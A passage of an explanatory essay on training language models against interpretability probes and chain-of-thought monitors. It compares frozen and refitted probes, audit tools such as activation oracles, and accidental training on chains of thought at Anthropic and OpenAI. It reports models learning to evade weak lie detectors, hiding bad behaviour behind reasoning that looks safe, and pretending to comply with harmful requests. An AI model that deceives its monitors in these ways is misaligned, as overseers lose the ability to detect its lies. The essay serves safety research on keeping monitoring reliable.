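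One such fact is how the probe's score reaches the model. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but describes an exception based on the human brain. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Believing that a friend is suffering can trigger a negative reward, which changes what a person wants but does not directly change the belief. So no gradient pushes the belief into a form that the reward system can't read.

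Byrnes later added the qualification that if a person happens to form a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will make similar plans more likely. Using a probe's score only as a reward has the same weakness. A language model also has no clean separation between beliefs and desires, so training on text can still alter what the probe reads.

In experiments so far, the original probes stayed much more accurate when their scores served only as rewards than when gradients passed through them. Some critics of Nanda had expected rewards to do more damage, because a model might learn a general way of avoiding detection that also defeats other probes.

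Those experiments may have been too easy. In the Countdown puzzle of Fel and colleagues, a model could earn the full reward without opening the forbidden file, so the penalty did not conflict with the task reward. Cundy and Gleave studied a harder case, in which raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth, and their models learned to evade weak detectors. Work by Kaufmann and colleagues, discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, supports the same distinction for chains of thought. Training pressure on the reasoning made it harder to monitor when that pressure conflicted with the reward for the output. A probe penalty is therefore riskiest when the task rewards lying, which is also when a developer would most want to use one.

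Mowshowitz takes the rule further and counts any use of the monitor's findings as pressure on the model. If a developer uses a monitor to find bugs that let a model cheat, and fixes only those, the cheating that survives will be the kind the monitor misses. OpenAI raised this possibility but had not seen it happen. Even MacDermott's method of discarding models that fail an audit applies some pressure, but far less than a penalty that passes gradients through a probe. The audit provides one yes-or-no answer per training run, while the penalty provides a score for every token and the direction in which to change each activation.

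### Frozen or refitted probes

Nanda worries more about methods that regularly retrain the probe, for example every 100 steps, than about training against a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit another that works. Regularly retraining the probe might produce a model that no simple probe can read, although Nanda expects it to make the training more effective. Mowshowitz, writing about monitors of written reasoning, expects a monitor that changes during training to have essentially the same effect as a fixed one.

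For probes, Nanda was right about effectiveness: Libon and colleagues reduced harmfulness far more with refitted probes than with frozen ones.

The results do not support Nanda's fear about readability. In Libon and colleagues' models, new linear probes detected harmfulness about equally well whether the training had been against a frozen probe or a continuously updated one. Fel and colleagues also found that a new linear probe worked whether or not they had refitted the training probe. Even after 400 updates on Mistral with gradients through the probe, new linear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.87 across layers.

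There are some signs of the problem Nanda described. For example, when Libon and colleagues retrained the probe from scratch, its readings were weaker at later layers. Fel and colleagues also found a nonlinear code in their small network, though it came from a projection rather than a penalty.

The tests could also miss a gradual decline in probe performance. Libon and colleagues evaluated each new probe on 250 examples per class, so the difference between two models with AUROCs near 0.88 has a sampling error of up to about 0.04. If each of ten training rounds lowered the AUROC by 0.02, every comparison with the previous round could look like noise while the total fell from 0.88 to 0.68. To catch this, a developer would have to compare each new model with the first one as well as with its predecessor.

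These studies also trained only low-rank adapters, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Nanda claimed that refitting would *eventually* make a model unreadable, and that could still happen with much longer training of a larger model.

### Checking one reader with another

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Schoen's objection that activations are the last place left to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and after that the activations. If the developer trains on the activations too and the bad ones disappear, the model may have learned to disguise them. This also makes the method hard to improve by trial and error, because the number of detected lies falls whether the model has become honest or the probe has stopped working.

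Nanda answers that interpretability includes many techniques, which won't necessarily all fail at once. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones might still work, and if all probes fail, activation oracles might still work. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, whereas an audit before release happens once and can use slower, more thorough tools. Goodfire suggests training with tools such as sparse autoencoders and keeping activation oracles and automated interpretability agents for the audit. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and recommends testing them extensively before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

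Two of the main studies in favour of probe-based rewards, *Features as Rewards* and the work of Fel and colleagues, come from researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Using interpretability to guide training is central to Goodfire's plans, so it has a commercial interest in whether probes should be used in training. Fel and colleagues report many failures, including the damage that gradients do to the original probe, which makes their work more credible, but replication by researchers without a stake would still help. Libon and colleagues, who work at universities and research institutes, provide some independent evidence, but they tested probes as a loss rather than a reward.

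The plan depends on how often the two sets of tools make the same mistakes. Suppose one tool from each set is tested on the same 1,000 lies, and each misses 100. If their misses are unrelated, the second tool will catch 90 of the 100 that the first misses. If the tools rely on similar features and 80 of their misses are the same, the second will catch only 20. Training against the first tool leaves mostly lies of the kind it misses, so an audit with the second can catch a much smaller share of them than the 90% it catches overall.

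Fel and colleagues report one case in which a nonlinear probe was a good backup. When LEACE made the linear probes in their image model fail, a nonlinear probe fitted beforehand kept working. But some of their last-layer penalties weakened both linear and nonlinear probes by partly erasing the background. In their language models, a new linear probe recovered nearly everything, so those experiments barely tested whether a nonlinear probe could catch what linear ones miss.

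Goodfire acknowledges that its tools may share weaknesses, because the most successful ones so far, such as sparse autoencoders, all rely on the same assumption about how models represent information. Goodfire is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can learn to read more complicated encodings.

Fel and colleagues note that when one model describes another's activations, the description can reflect the describing model's own knowledge. This is a problem for detecting dishonesty, because an oracle might correctly report that a statement is false without revealing whether the other model believes it. Nanda also listed the effect of probe training on oracles as an open question. A developer could test this effect by training a model against a probe until the probe fails, then checking whether an oracle still detects the remaining lies, and does so better than it would from the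 text alone.

Training can change a signal even when the objective leaves it out. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on outputs can produce reasoning that looks safe but hides bad behaviour. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so training reinforces both. Activations could change in a similar way, but when Fel and colleagues trained on the preferences of a judge that read only the text, the original harmfulness probe kept nearly all of its accuracy.

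*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which the developer evaluates a version of the model from before any training on interpretability. The developer trusts the final version no more than the earlier one and makes both equally available. This protects the audit, but the extra training could introduce new problems. Some of Libon and colleagues' models, for example, learned to pretend to comply with harmful requests. The compromise is also harder to apply if ordinary training resumes afterwards, because new kinds of misbehaviour can then arise and repeated rounds of training against the probe would preserve the ones it misses.

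### What developers do in practice

Even if a safe way to train on activations exists, developers may adopt an unsafe one first. Schoen expects companies to assume that a useful method leaves their detectors intact unless someone has shown otherwise. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily produce such evidence, but adds that they would have to show either that the method fails at its purpose or that the tool it breaks is useful. Nanda also expected adoption to be slow, because frontier training systems are highly optimised and hard to change. Others replied that adding a probe's score to a reward would take a few days of engineering.

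Companies' handling of chains of thought suggests what to expect if they try to keep probes out of training. OpenAI advised against strong direct training pressure on chains of thought, and in January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers generally avoid training them to "look nice". But such a rule is easy to break by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and a separate, much smaller incident had already affected one of them.

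OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded chains of thought during RL. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how even rare exposure could matter. If a model mentions misaligned goals in a tiny share of those transcripts, and the grader lowers its reward only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stays the same. A general monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff considered this unlikely. An honesty probe could fail in the same way, with its AUROC on instructed lies staying steady while rarer, unprompted lies become undetectable.

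Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most errors that put the chain of thought into reward inputs would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. A random sample of 100 reward inputs will almost certainly reveal the error if 8% of inputs contain the chain of thought, but has only about a 1% chance of doing so if one in 10,000 does. To detect small leaks, Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in a transcript and testing whether the reward changes. A developer could run a similar test on an audit probe by replacing its scores with random numbers. If any reward, data filter or choice of checkpoint changes by more than its normal variation, the probe is influencing training.

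It is harder to tell how much companies rely on activations. Google uses probes to screen prompts for misuse in Gemini, which is a different task from auditing the model's honesty. Nanda observed in February 2026 that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and regarded this use as experimental. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on being able to monitor chains of thought, so protecting them was not a top priority. A company that bases no safety claim on its honesty probes has similarly little reason to keep them out of training.
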